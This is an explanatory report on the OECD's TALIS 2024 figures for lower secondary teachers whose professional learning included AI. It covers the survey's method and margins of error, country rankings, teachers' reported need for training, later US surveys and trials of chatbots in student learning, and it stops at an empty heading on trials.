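# Teacher training in AI across countries: the OECD's 2024 survey figures and the national policies behind them

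## How the OECD counted teachers trained in AI

On average across OECD education systems, 38% of lower secondary teachers said in 2024 that their professional learning over the past year had included the use of artificial intelligence (AI). The share was 76% in Singapore and 9% in France.

These figures appear in *Developing teacher expertise*, a chapter of the OECD's main report on its Teaching and Learning International Survey, or TALIS. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) is an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich democracies. It surveyed teachers and school principals by questionnaire for TALIS in 2008, 2013, 2018 and 2024. The question about training in AI was new in 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the 38%.

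### Who took part

In TALIS, an "education system" is any unit with its own results. Most are countries, but Alberta is the only part of Canada in the survey, and Shanghai is the only part of China. Belgium's Flemish and French Communities have separate figures. Many of the world's largest school systems are not in the survey, including those of India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Russia, Mexico, Germany and the United Kingdom.

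The OECD's *Launch of the Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS) 2024* (2025) reports that the survey sampled about 280,000 teachers in 17,000 schools across 55 education systems. The 280,000 figure probably includes principals, because the participation tables in the OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024* (2025) add up to about 189,000 lower secondary teachers, 79,000 teachers at other levels and 16,000 principals. Schleicher, the OECD's education director, mistakenly describes all 280,000 as lower secondary teachers in *TALIS 2024 Insights and Interpretations* (2025).

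The main results cover lower secondary teachers (grades 7 to 9 in the American version of the survey) because only that level allows a broad comparison. Each system could run the survey at up to three levels of schooling, and 53 ran it in lower secondary schools, compared with 15 in primary and 8 in upper secondary. The results do not necessarily apply to teachers at other levels. In Australia, the OECD found that the share of teachers whose learning had covered AI was 30 percentage points lower in primary schools than in lower secondary ones. Lower secondary teachers include anyone who teaches at that level as part of their regular duties, however few the hours, but not substitutes or teachers on long-term leave.

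### What a "yes" means

The survey asked teachers whether each topic on a list was "included in your professional learning activities during the last 12 months". The seventh topic, just after technical skills for digital tools, was "Using artificial intelligence for teaching and learning", and teachers could answer only yes or no. "Trained in AI" is shorthand that did not appear in the questionnaire. The wording quoted here is from the American version, which is included in *2024 Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS 2024) Main Study Data Collection* (2023) by the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), the US government agency that ran the survey there.

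Professional learning here includes courses, workshops, conferences, coaching, visits to other schools, informal networks of teachers and "self-initiated learning activities". A teacher who spent an evening watching videos about ChatGPT could therefore truthfully answer yes. Initial teacher training does not count.

So a "yes" leaves a lot open. Imagine one teacher who completed a compulsory 30-hour course from the education ministry, and another who went to a workshop on digital tools where the presenter spent ten minutes on chatbots. Both would tick yes, and their answers would be indistinguishable in the data. The AI item carries no information about:

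- how many hours the teacher spent on AI
- who provided the training
- whether attendance was compulsory
- whether AI was the subject of the course or one item in it
- whether the training was any good.

Teachers rated the effect of their professional learning on their teaching, but they gave one rating for the whole year's activities, so the effect of the part about AI cannot be separated out. The OECD also cautions that it has no information on how long activities lasted. Yet the same chapter describes almost 40% of teachers as having been "trained on this subject". That is a stronger claim than the question supports, because the 38% of teachers behind the figure said only that AI had come up in their professional learning.

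Teachers who reported no professional learning skipped the list of topics. The OECD labels its result as a percentage of lower secondary teachers, but the calculation may have left out those who skipped the list. If it did, the share among all lower secondary teachers would be about 36.5% rather than 38%, since about 96% of teachers in the average OECD system took part in some professional learning.

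Directly above the list, the OECD defined "artificial intelligence" as "the capacity for computers to perform tasks traditionally thought to involve human intelligence", and gave making predictions, suggesting decisions and generating text as examples. This is much broader than generative AI, which covers systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request. As the OECD points out, the definition also includes speech recognition, image recognition and learning analytics, the automated analysis of data about students. A session on software that picks the next exercise based on a student's earlier answers would therefore count. It is hard to know how many teachers read the definition that literally, since someone answering in 2024 may well have thought of ChatGPT first.

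TALIS asked teachers separately whether they had been trained in AI and whether they had used it in their work during the past year, so a teacher could say yes to one and no to the other. The two rates are close and easy to confuse. The Singapore Ministry of Education's *Singapore Teachers Embrace Digital Technologies and Benefit from Strong Professional Development* (2025) reports that 75% of the country's teachers had used AI and 76% had taken part in professional learning about it, against OECD averages of 36% and 38%.

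### Which training was early enough to count

The question covered the 12 months before a teacher filled in the questionnaire, so the dates covered differed between countries and even between colleagues. Data collection began on 1 February 2024 in the northern hemisphere and on 1 June in the southern, according to the IEA (2024), the international research association that led the fieldwork consortium.

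In Singapore, for example, teachers answered the survey between April and August 2024, according to the Singapore Ministry of Education. The 12-month window therefore began in April 2023 for teachers who answered in April, and in August 2023 for those who answered in August. Training in early 2023 was too old to count for anyone, and a workshop in July 2024 could count only for teachers who had not yet answered. Training after August 2024 came too late to count.

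This timing matters for judging national policies. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a couple of months before the earliest windows opened. For its response to show up in the 2024 results, a government had to go from announcing a policy to training teachers within roughly a year and a half. The answers were more than a year old when the OECD published the results on 7 October 2025, so a country with a low figure may have trained most of its teachers since.

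### How precise the percentages are

TALIS is a sample survey, so each national figure has some random error. The OECD describes a two-stage design in which statisticians sort a system's schools into groups and draw schools at random within each group, then draw teachers at random within each chosen school. The standard plan is 200 schools with 20 teachers in each, or 4,000 teachers. Weights then adjust for teachers' unequal chances of selection and for those who did not respond.

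Surveying 20 teachers from one school is cheaper than surveying one teacher from each of 20 schools, but it yields less information. If a principal brings in a speaker on AI for the whole staff, each additional answer from that school adds little. Statisticians measure how alike colleagues' answers are with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in answers that lies between schools. It is 0 if colleagues' answers are no more alike than those of teachers from different schools, and 1 if all the teachers within each school give the same answer.

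Suppose the intraclass correlation for the AI question is 0.1. This is an assumption for illustration; the true value will vary between systems. The loss of information, called the design effect, is then:

design effect = 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9

Dividing 4,000 by 2.9 gives an effective sample of about 1,380. In other words, the 4,000 clustered teachers are worth about as much as 1,380 teachers picked independently. For a system where 38% of teachers say yes, the 95% margin of error is:

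1.96 × √(0.38 × 0.62 ÷ 1,380) ≈ 0.026, or about 2.6 percentage points

Without the clustering, the margin would have been 1.5 points. The margin for the gap between two such systems is about 3.6 points, so a difference of two or three points between neighbours in a ranking may be only sampling error. But sampling error cannot explain gaps of 30 points or more. Even if the intraclass correlation were 0.3, meaning that schools differed a great deal, the margin on a single system's figure would still be under 4 points.

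The OECD estimates these errors from the data by recalculating each result many times on different parts of the sample. Singapore's sample included all 145 public secondary schools, so chance in the selection of schools adds little to its errors.

### The OECD average and the asterisk

The 38% is the unweighted average of the results of 27 OECD education systems, not the share of all teachers in the OECD. Iceland, with about 2,000 lower secondary teachers, counts as much as the United States, with about 1.2 million. The average is therefore reasonable for judging whether a country such as France is below the typical system, but it is a poor estimate of how many teachers have had any training in AI. It includes Korea and France. Singapore, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are not OECD members, so their high figures do not raise it.

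Random sampling also works only if the people picked respond. Teachers who ignore a questionnaire may differ from those who complete it, and a larger sample does not fix this non-response bias. The OECD puts an asterisk next to systems that missed its participation standards and leaves them out of the average. For lower secondary teachers, these are Alberta, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Norway. Overall participation in New Zealand was 31.5%.

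The systems that matter most for the AI question have no asterisk, but their response rates differ considerably. The table gives the OECD's participation data for them, with the United States for comparison.

| System | Schools | Teachers | Overall participation | OECD's rating | In the OECD average? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 156 | 3,355 | 95.3% | Good | No |
| Korea | 169 | 3,098 | 76.2% | Fair | Yes |
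| Kazakhstan | 377 | 7,360 | 99.3% | Good | No |
| United Arab Emirates | 212 | 4,369 | 97.9% | Good | No |
| France | 161 | 2,877 | 62.4% | Good | Yes |
| French Community of Belgium | 130 | 2,731 | 74.9% | Good | Only as part of Belgium |
| United States | 154 | 1,988 | 49.8% | Poor | Yes |

In France, only 9% of the teachers who answered said they had learned about AI, but more than a third of the intended sample is missing. For France's true share to reach the average of 38%, about 86% of the missing teachers would have had to say yes. That is not believable, though non-response might move the French figure by a few points.

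### Comparing answers across countries

The more serious doubt is whether the answers are accurate, since everything in TALIS is self-reported and nobody checked the replies against attendance records. The OECD gives several reasons why direct comparisons between countries on such measures "warrant caution as they can be misleading".

People in different cultures use questionnaires differently; some tend towards moderate answers and others towards extreme ones. A yes-or-no question doesn't allow for degrees of agreement, but a general readiness to agree could still raise a country's figure. Social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that looks good, could also affect the results. Teachers whose ministry has spent years telling them that AI matters may feel that answering "no" means admitting they have fallen behind. In a country where many teachers distrust the technology, they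 would feel less pressure to claim they had been trained in it.

The OECD also mentions memory and interpretation, and both seem especially relevant here. Teachers had to recall a full year of meetings, courses and reading, then decide whether AI had been "included". One teacher might count a passing remark in a staff meeting, while another might count only a course with AI in its title. Statistical tests can sometimes detect that people in different countries understand questions differently, but they rely on comparing answers to several related questions, so they are of little use for a single yes-or-no item.

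## What the 2024 survey found

On average across the OECD, 38% of lower secondary teachers said their professional learning over the past year had included AI. The share was above 60% in only four education systems: Singapore (76%), Korea, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The French Community of Belgium (16%) and France (9%) were at the low end.

### Where each system stands

When the results came out in October 2025, the OECD presented a chart ranking all 53 systems with lower secondary data. A system's place between others with known rates limits what its own rate can be. For example, Shanghai came sixth, below the four systems that exceeded 60% but above the OECD average, so its rate must be between 38% and 60%. The table applies the same reasoning to a selection of systems. Its ranks count Belgium's two Communities separately and leave out Belgium as a whole.

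| Rank | Education system | AI training rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Singapore | 76% |
| 2 | United Arab Emirates | 60–76% |
| 3 | Korea | 60–76% |
| 4 | Kazakhstan | 60–76% |
| 6 | Shanghai | 38–60% |
| 8 | Slovenia | 38–60% |
| 12 | Australia | 38–60% |
| 18 | Estonia | 38–60% |
| 21 | United States | 38–60% |
| 30 | Finland | 38–60% |
| – | OECD average | 38% |
| 42 | Italy | 16–38% |
| 45 | Spain | 16–38% |
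| 49 | Japan | 16–38% |
| 51 | Morocco | 16–38% |
| 52 | French Community of Belgium | 16% |
| 53 | France | 9% |

The difference between Korea in third place and Kazakhstan in fourth matters little, given the sampling error. The broader order is more informative, and it doesn't divide neatly by region or wealth. Korea and Shanghai were near the top, but Japan was near the bottom. Uzbekistan (5th) and Viet Nam (9th) are much poorer than Iceland (47th) and Denmark (50th), yet their teachers were more likely to have learned about AI. Belgium's Flemish Community came 34th, a little below the average, and its French Community came second to last.

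Of the 27 systems in the OECD average, 14 were above it and 13 below, so the average is a fair description of the middle of the group and not the result of a few extreme countries.

The OECD titled its chart "Education systems offer different levels of guidance". *Using Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, also treats the rates as evidence of how quickly education systems have responded. The survey question does not fully support either reading, because it also covered learning that teachers arranged for themselves. A high rate could mean that a ministry trained its teachers or that many teachers arranged their own learning.

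### AI compared with other training topics

Teachers' own subjects were still the most common focus of professional learning in 2024. The table compares AI with three other topics, using OECD averages. The last column shows the share of teachers who reported a "high" need for professional learning on each topic.

| Topic | Included in teachers' learning | High need |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject taught | 74% | 12% |
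| Teaching with digital tools | 67% | about 20% |
| Technical skills for digital tools | 62% | about 20% |
| Using AI for teaching and learning | 38% | 29% |

Teachers could say yes to as many topics as applied, so the 38% overlaps with the 67% and is not an addition to it.

AI was a long way behind the other three topics, but the OECD finds the figure surprisingly high given how recently the technology had spread. It suggests that this could be "a positive example" of training adapting quickly. That seems fair up to a point. Half of teachers had covered ways to support students' social and emotional learning, and AI was only 12 points behind, though schools have had far less time to organise courses on it.

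Between 2018 and 2024, the share of teachers with training on digital tools rose by 12 percentage points on average. It rose by 25 to 36 points in Brazil, Czechia, the Flemish Community of Belgium, Portugal and Romania. It fell by 6 points in France, 11 in Iceland, 16 in Sweden and 25 in Finland.

The AI ranking only partly matches the changes in digital training. Czechia ranked 11th for AI, and France, Iceland and Sweden were all below average, as those changes would suggest. But Portugal ranked 43rd despite its large expansion of digital training, and Finland was slightly above average for AI despite having the steepest fall in digital training.

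Some of the extreme results for AI training extend to other topics. More than four in five teachers in Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates, Shanghai and Uzbekistan had training on social and emotional learning, compared with one in five in France and the French Community of Belgium. The French Community was also the only system where fewer than half of teachers (43%) had covered their own subject. The low AI rates in these two French-speaking systems are therefore partly an instance of the little training they report on several topics. But the gap is wider for AI, where Kazakhstan's rate was more than six times France's, compared with at least four times for social and emotional learning.

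### Experience and school level

Age and experience made little difference to whether teachers had learned about AI. On average, 40% of novice teachers (those with up to five years of experience) had done so, compared with 37% of experienced teachers (those with more than ten). This three-point gap is smaller than the eight-point gap for training on classroom management (57% and 49%), but the OECD describes it as one of the more pronounced differences between the two groups and says it probably reflects novices' greater openness to modern tools.

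Another possible explanation is that novices were about twice as likely as experienced teachers to be enrolled in a formal qualification programme (29% against 15%). These programmes count as professional learning when a serving teacher takes one, and a newly written course may well have included a session on AI. The published averages cannot show whether this explains the difference. In any case, the education system teachers work in matters far more than how long they have been teaching.

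In the 15 systems that surveyed both primary and lower secondary teachers, AI training rates tended to be lower in primary schools. Korea was the only system where primary teachers were ahead. Australia had the largest gap, at 30 percentage points. Since its lower secondary rate was between 38% and 60%, its primary rate must have been between about 8% and 30%. Most Australian primary teachers therefore had no AI training, even though the survey's main results put the country above average.

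Primary teachers' stated needs were much closer to those of secondary teachers. Australian primary teachers, for example, were far less likely to have had training in AI, but not much less likely to report a high need for it. In five of the 15 systems, a smaller share of primary teachers reported a high need, but the difference was never more than 6 points. In Brazil and Morocco, primary teachers were more likely than lower secondary teachers to report a high need.

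Upper secondary teachers were significantly more likely than lower secondary teachers to have learned about AI in Denmark, Portugal, Saudi Arabia and Slovenia. Denmark's and Portugal's low places in the main ranking therefore understate how much training teachers of older students had received.

### Who wants training, and who has had it

Teachers were more likely to report a high need for training in AI than in any other topic. On average across the OECD, 29% reported a high need for AI training, compared with about 25% for teaching students with special education needs. The share was more than half in Costa Rica, Morocco and Shanghai, and less than one in five in the Flemish Community of Belgium, Estonia, Italy, the Netherlands, North Macedonia and Slovenia.

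Thirty percent of experienced teachers reported a high need for training in AI, compared with 24% of novices. A larger share of novices, 30%, reported a high need for help with classroom management.

Almost 20% of teachers reported a high need for AI training but had received none. The equivalent share was roughly 10% each for special education and classroom management. For AI training, it was just over half in Morocco and about a third in Chile, Costa Rica and Türkiye.

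It is tempting to treat need as the reverse of training, so that a country with many trained teachers should have few who want more. The averages do not support this. Taking "almost 20%" as 20, they imply roughly the following split for every 100 teachers in a typical OECD system:

| | High need | No high need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning included AI | 9 | 29 | 38 |
| Learning did not include AI | 20 | 42 | 62 |
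| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

Of the 38 teachers who had learned about AI, 9 (24%) still reported a high need for training in it, compared with 20 (32%) of the 62 who had not. Teachers who had learned about AI were somewhat less likely to report a high need. The largest group had neither had training nor reported a high need for it.

Comparisons between countries also show that the number of teachers trained is a poor guide to how many will want more training. More than half of teachers reported a high need in both Shanghai, which ranked 6th for training, and Morocco, which ranked 51st. Fewer than a fifth did in Slovenia, which ranked 8th, and Italy, which ranked 42nd.

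In about half of education systems, the OECD found that teachers who had learned about AI were less likely to report a high need for training in it, but in eight systems they were more likely to. The OECD suggests that the training in those eight may have been poor, or may have shown teachers how much they didn't know. A teacher who has never tried a chatbot may see no need for a course, while a teacher who has just spent an afternoon learning to plan lessons with a chatbot may have questions about accuracy and student privacy.

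The direction of cause is also unclear. The OECD interprets the more common pattern, in which training goes with lower need, as a sign that the training worked. But TALIS surveyed each teacher only once. Teachers who were already confident with technology may have been the first to sign up, so their need would have been low before the course. Teachers who felt a strong need may also have looked for a course, which would tend to link training with higher need.

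Teachers may also report a low need for training because they are not interested in AI. The OECD reports that three in four teachers who had not used AI said they lacked the knowledge or skills to teach with it. Non-users made up about 64% of teachers, so about 48% of all teachers had not used AI and said they lacked these skills. Yet only 29% of teachers reported a high need to learn them. About half of the non-users thought AI should not be used in teaching, which would give them little reason to request a course on it.

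Teachers in some countries report a high need for training in almost everything. More than 40% of teachers in Japan, Kazakhstan, Shanghai, Uzbekistan and Viet Nam reported a high need for training in subject knowledge, teaching methods for their subject and student assessment, compared with OECD averages of 12% to 16%. These systems are not known for badly prepared teachers, so Shanghai's high figure for AI partly reflects how teachers there answer such questions, or how much their schools expect of them. In Korea, according to the OECD, AI was not among the three topics in which teachers most often reported a high need, even though 37% reported a high need in the third-ranked topic.

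A ministry that sent its training budget wherever reported need was highest would pass over teachers who know little about AI and have not thought about it much. The unmet-need figure is a better guide to demand than either rate alone because it counts teachers who want training and have not had any. But it leaves out the 42% of teachers who had no training and did not report a high need, some of whom may have students who use chatbots every day.

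### What gets in the way

TALIS asked about barriers to professional learning in general, so its results don't show what kept teachers from AI training. The most common obstacle was time. On average, 63% of teachers said other commitments or responsibilities left them no time for professional learning, up 25 percentage points from 2018. In Australia, the increase was 43 points. Almost 60% said training clashed with their work schedule, and 46% said it cost too much.

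Teachers seem more likely than other workers to miss out on training they want. In the OECD's separate Survey of Adult Skills, 34% of teachers said they had wanted training that they were unable to take, compared with 24% of adults in other professions.

Still, teachers who report a barrier to training may still get it. Nearly all teachers took part in some professional learning, including most of those who said they had no time for it. In Korea, the clearest example, 93% of teachers cited a lack of time and 87% a schedule conflict, according to the OECD, and 64% said they had no incentive to take part. The first two shares are far above average, yet Korea had one of the four highest AI training rates. Novices also tended to be more likely than experienced teachers to say they lacked time, but slightly more of them had learned about AI.

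The barriers probably affect the kind of training teachers get. A teacher with no free afternoons can watch a short video but can't attend a course that runs for weeks. In more than half of systems, teachers in rural schools were more likely to name distance as a barrier. Online courses can help with distance, but they don't free up time in the school day.

### Counts since 2024

The 38% figure is more than two years old and is not a reliable measure of the current level. More recent counts come mainly from the United States, and none is based on the TALIS question.

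The survey closest in time to TALIS is by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, and covers the 2024–25 school year. GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026) reports that only about half of teachers had received some training or information about AI from someone at their school. Counting information as well as training should make this figure higher than the TALIS measure would, but leaving out outside courses and private study should make it lower. The US rate in TALIS was somewhere between 38% and 60%, so "about half" does not show whether training had become more common.

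Most American educators had received some professional development on using AI in their work by November 2026, according to *Teachers Pinpoint What's Missing in Professional Development About AI* (Langreo, 2026), an article based on research by the newspaper Education Week. This result fits with the reasonable assumption that training has spread, but it does not update the 38% figure. TALIS asked about the previous 12 months, whereas a count of everyone who has ever had training can only go up as long as the same people stay in the job. "Educators" may also include school leaders and teachers at every level.

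*AI Raises Big Questions for the Future of Teacher Education* (Klein, 2026), published in the same newspaper, reports that most American teacher education programmes now offer at least some instruction on AI. This finding cannot be compared with the 38%, because it counts programmes rather than teachers and concerns initial training. It does suggest that future teachers will start their careers knowing more about AI.

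Discussions of training also cite figures on AI use, which need to be read with care. Gallup found that 59% of American school educators had used AI tools in the past year (Brenan, 2026, *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*). The Center for Democracy & Technology put the share of teachers using AI in 2024–25 at 85%. Since two surveys in one country can differ by 26 points on AI use, a ten-point difference between an American poll and TALIS on training means very little.

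Governments often publish headcounts instead of percentages. More than 200,000 teachers in Kazakhstan have completed a free course on AI, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Expands Free AI Training for Teachers Nationwide*. This is firmer evidence than a survey answer in one respect, because it counts teachers who finished a particular course. But most of the participants were primary school teachers, who are not included in the 38% or in Kazakhstan's own TALIS rate.

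Figures from other OECD publications also need careful reading. *Education at a Glance 2026* (2026), the latest edition of the OECD's yearly collection of education statistics, has a special focus on teacher shortages. The series draws on several OECD surveys, including TALIS, so a figure in a 2026 volume may still describe 2024. PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, samples students, so a PISA result on staff training would not describe the same group of teachers. Only another round of TALIS could provide a figure directly comparable with the 38%, and the last two rounds were six years apart.

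## What the OECD concluded in January 2026, and whether training helps

The OECD launched its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*, a report on generative AI in education, at an online event on 20 January 2026 (OECD, *Launch of the 2026 Digital Education Outlook*, 2026). In the report, the OECD (2026) argues that chatbots can improve the work students hand in without improving what they learn. It looks to teachers for much of the solution, so it matters a good deal whether training them in AI works.

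The report's overview chapter gives TALIS figures for teachers' use of AI but not for their training in it. On average, 36% of lower secondary teachers used AI, with rates of about 75% in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates and under 20% in France and Japan. On training, the OECD notes only that nearly all education systems with policies on generative AI offer teachers some professional learning about it, such as online courses and workshops, and that TALIS found "big variations" in uptake.

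The press release that the OECD (2025) issued with the TALIS results in October 2025 is a better source for the training rates themselves. It gives the OECD average, the highest rate (Singapore) and the lowest (France). In March 2026, Schleicher (2026) plotted the training rates against rates of AI use in a slide presentation, *Exploring Effective Uses of Generative AI in Education*.

### Why the figures for AI use disagree

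Confusing the AI use rate with the AI training rate makes little difference for Singapore, where they are 75% and 76%, but it matters more elsewhere. Education International puts France's use rate at 14%, against a training rate of 9%.

Sources give three different figures for the average rate of AI use. The usual one is 36%, which Schleicher labels "OECD average-27", so it is a mean across 27 OECD systems, like the 38% for training. The OECD (2026) gives 37% on its web page for the Outlook, and Education International gives 41%. Neither organisation explains the difference.

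The averages most likely differ because they cover different groups of systems. Alberta, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Norway, which the OECD normally leaves out, all had above-average rates of AI use, so including them would raise the average. The four would need a mean rate of about 44% to lift it from 36% to 37%, which is plausible given that New Zealand ranked third for AI use and Alberta seventh. But including them can't explain the 41% figure, because that would require a mean of about 75%, as high as Singapore's rate, and the Netherlands ranked only just above the average.

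The 41% figure could be an average of all 53 systems that Education International mislabelled as an OECD average. Twenty of the 25 systems outside the OECD average had above-average AI use, and the 25 would need a mean of about 47% to bring the overall figure to 41%. This is a guess, and some evidence counts against it. Education International's averages for teachers' opinions, such as the 72% who think AI lets students pass off others' work as their own, match the OECD's usual averages.

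The OECD has also published conflicting averages for what teachers use AI to do. Its press release says that 73% of teachers who use AI do so to learn about or summarise a topic, and 69% to generate lesson plans. *Teaching for today's world*, a chapter of the main TALIS report, gives these figures as 68% and 64%.

The safest number to compare with the 38% training rate is 36%. It is not a worldwide figure, although The Financial Express' *Singapore teachers among most active users of AI in education* calls it the "global average".

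### Better work without more learning

The clearest evidence for the OECD's argument comes from a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students in grades 9 to 11 in Türkiye. The students practised mathematics in 90-minute sessions. One group worked as usual, with their notes and textbook. A second used a standard chatbot running GPT-4, the model then behind ChatGPT. The third used a GPT-4 tutor designed to guide students without giving them the answer. All the students then took a closed-book exam without AI.

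The table shows the results as the OECD reports them, compared with students who had no AI.

| Group | Practice results | Exam results |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | About the same |

These differences are relative to the scores of students without AI. Suppose those students had averaged 40 out of 100 in both practice and the exam. The standard chatbot group would have scored about 59 in practice and 33 in the exam, and the tutoring group about 91 and 40.

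The 17% drop applies only to students who had the standard chatbot. Someone reading a summary that lists the 48%, the 127% and then the 17% could easily think that everyone who used AI did worse once they lost access to it.

Still, students who used the tutoring version ended up knowing only about as much as classmates with a textbook, even though they did more than twice as well during practice. The OECD takes this as a hint that some tools sold as educational may do little for learning.

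Two studies of Chinese university students suggest how this happens. In a randomised trial by Fan and colleagues, students revised an essay alone, with a human expert, with a checklist or with a chatbot. The chatbot group produced the best essays but gained no more knowledge than the other groups and did less to evaluate their own work. Chen and colleagues compared students who asked a human expert for help with students who asked a chatbot. Students with an expert tended to work out what they needed before asking and weigh the advice before using it, while some students with a chatbot asked for a fix and applied it straight away. Researchers call this "metacognitive laziness", meaning that students leave the chatbot to do the planning and checking that would have helped them learn.

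The OECD acknowledges that most of this research covers very short periods. The Turkish trial also used a model far less capable than the ones students now have on their phones. A stronger chatbot may explain mathematics better, but it also makes copying more rewarding because the copied answer is more likely to be right. We can't tell from the trial which effect would be larger.

General-purpose chatbots do not always hinder learning, either. In a randomised trial in nine Nigerian secondary schools, De Simone and colleagues gave students in an after-school programme access to Microsoft Copilot, which also ran on GPT-4. The students worked in pairs, and teachers showed them how to use the chatbot and what to ask it. The researchers found a medium-sized gain in learning.

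The same underlying model was associated with lower exam results in Türkiye and higher ones in Nigeria. It is unclear whether the teachers explain the difference, because the Nigerian programme differed in several ways at once and the trial did not compare guided students with students who had Copilot without guidance.

Another possible explanation for good results is that the software matters more than the teacher. Kestin and colleagues built an AI tutor for a Harvard physics course, using the same teaching principles as the course's in-person classes. Students learned more from the tutor, in less time, than they did in class. The trial lasted two weeks and involved undergraduates at one of the world's most selective universities, so the result may well not hold for 13-year-olds. If purpose-built tools like this do work for them, governments might get more from buying good software than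 from sending every teacher on a course.

### What the OECD asks governments to do

The OECD recommends both routes. It wants governments to encourage the development of educational AI tools that teachers help design, and to provide "sustained professional learning" along with devices, internet connections and teaching materials that fit the curriculum. Schleicher writes in his slides that teachers need "ongoing AI literacy, not one-off training".

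The OECD's advice on students explains why teachers would need so much support. It says students should build up knowledge and independent thinking first without generative AI, then with educational tools, and only then with general-purpose chatbots. The OECD gives teachers the job of deciding when a class is ready for each step and setting work that a chatbot can't simply complete. It says teachers should also check whatever AI produces for them and take responsibility for it.

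On its web page for the Outlook, the OECD sets no target for the share of teachers to train or the hours of training they should receive. The TALIS question would be little use for checking progress because it does not cover the length of training. A country could move from one-off sessions to sustained programmes without its rate changing.

The content of the training also matters. In a 2025 survey by European Schoolnet, a network of education ministries, 19 out of 20 European countries named teachers' generative AI literacy as a priority. The OECD describes this literacy as the ability to use generative AI to prepare and deliver lessons, plus a broad understanding of the technology. A course could meet that description without covering what teachers should do when students use ChatGPT for homework.

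In one university computer science course, Kosar and colleagues changed the home assignments so that a chatbot could not complete them directly, had students defend their code aloud, and moved the mid-term exam to paper. After these changes, students with and without access to generative AI learned about the same amount.

Few teachers can make changes like these after an afternoon of training in writing prompts. Most teachers who used AI used it for preparation, with 68% reading up on a topic and 64% generating lesson plans or activities. Teachers may welcome training that makes those tasks faster, but it doesn't address the main problem the Outlook identifies.

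### Training and use go together

Teachers are more likely to have used AI in education systems where more of them have learned about it. Schleicher's chart plots each system's training rate against its use rate. The correlation is strong, with an R² of 0.70, which means that a straight line based on training rates accounts for 70% of the variation in use rates between systems.

The link is looser than that number may suggest. The table compares ranks for a selection of the 53 systems.

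| Education system | Rank for AI training | Rank for AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 1 | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | 2 | 1 |
| Korea | 3 | 25 |
| Kazakhstan | 4 | 8 |
| Slovenia | 8 | 37 |
| Australia | 12 | 4 |
| Finland | 30 | 44 |
| Japan | 49 | 52 |
| French Community of Belgium | 52 | 50 |
| France | 53 | 53 |

Korea had one of the highest training rates in the survey but only middling AI use, and Slovenia had a high training rate but below-average use. Australian teachers used AI more than the country's training rank would suggest. Training doesn't reliably lead teachers to use AI, and many start using it without training.

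Schleicher titled the chart "Teachers who learn more about AI use more AI", which is a claim about individual teachers, but the chart compares education systems. For example, two systems might have 100 teachers each, with 50 trained and 50 using AI in the first, and 20 trained and 20 using AI in the second. The chart would show AI use rising with training whether the 50 AI users in the first system were the 50 trained teachers or the other 50.

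The national figures set some limits on the overlap. In Singapore, 75% of teachers used AI and 76% had learned about it, so at least 51% must have done both. In France, 14% used AI and only 9% had learned about it, so at least 5% of teachers, more than a third of those who used AI, did so without recent training.

In France, many teachers were clearly using AI without training, and even in Singapore up to 24% of teachers could have done so. Education International describes a strong relationship between training and use, and takes it as a sign that "teachers are not using artificial intelligence independently". These findings make that conclusion hard to accept as it stands.

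The link probably also holds among individual teachers, but that would not show that training causes use. TALIS questioned each teacher once, and both questions covered the previous 12 months, so the answers don't show which came first. A teacher may have tried a chatbot after taking a course, or signed up for a course after months of using ChatGPT because of that experience.

The two answers can even describe the same activity, since private study counts as professional learning. A teacher who spent a weekend working out how to plan lessons with ChatGPT could truthfully say yes to both questions. This overlap may explain some of the correlation.

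Other causes could raise both rates. A ministry that builds AI tools into its national teaching platform will probably also run courses on them, and teachers would use the tools to some extent even without the courses. Enthusiasm for technology could also raise both rates, as could a tendency to say yes in questionnaires, since both rates come from the same people's answers to the same questionnaire. Schleicher says of another TALIS result, the link between teachers' autonomy and their confidence, that the survey shows a correlation and can't identify its cause.

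There is some reason to think training plays a part. Most teachers who hadn't used AI said they lacked the skills to teach with it. In a survey of about 4,000 teachers in Estonia, Granström and Oppi found that the best predictors of AI use were teachers' readiness (including their confidence, access to tools and support from their institution) and their belief that AI was useful in practice. Years of experience made no difference once they accounted for these. Training could plausibly improve confidence, but using AI also makes people more confident with it, so the Estonian survey has the same weakness as TALIS.

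More AI use is also an odd measure of success, given what the OECD argues about chatbots. In his slides, for example, Schleicher advises teachers not to outsource assessment to AI. In TALIS, an average of 26% of teachers who used AI did so to assess or mark students' work. According to Schleicher, the share was at least half in Kazakhstan and Viet Nam and 85% in Uzbekistan, and all three were among the nine systems with the highest training rates. Some of these teachers may check every mark before giving it to a student, but figures for AI use don't separate them from teachers who don't check.

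### How teachers rate their training

On average, 55% of teachers said the professional learning they did over the past year had improved their teaching "quite a bit" or "a lot", according to the OECD. That rating covers training on all topics, not just AI. Almost all teachers said this in Albania, Brazil, Portugal and Viet Nam, compared with about a third in Finland, France, the French Community of Belgium, Norway and Sweden.

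The results depend on what teachers are asked. In the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, about 83% of teachers called their last training activity "moderately" or "very" useful. Many teachers evidently find a course useful without thinking it has changed how they teach. The lower figure is more relevant to AI training because the OECD wants teachers to change what happens in lessons.

Teachers' views on whether their training had an impact were a better predictor of meeting their lesson aims than the topic of the training. This could mean that the quality of training matters more than its subject, in which case the share of teachers whose learning "included" AI is a poor measure of the benefit to students. However, teachers rated both the training and their lessons themselves, and an optimistic teacher would tend to rate both highly.

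Teachers' reported need for AI training is not a reliable measure of training quality either. In eight systems, teachers who had learned about AI were more likely than those who had not to report a high need, but the OECD could not tell whether their training was poor or had shown them how much they had left to learn.

### What trials have measured

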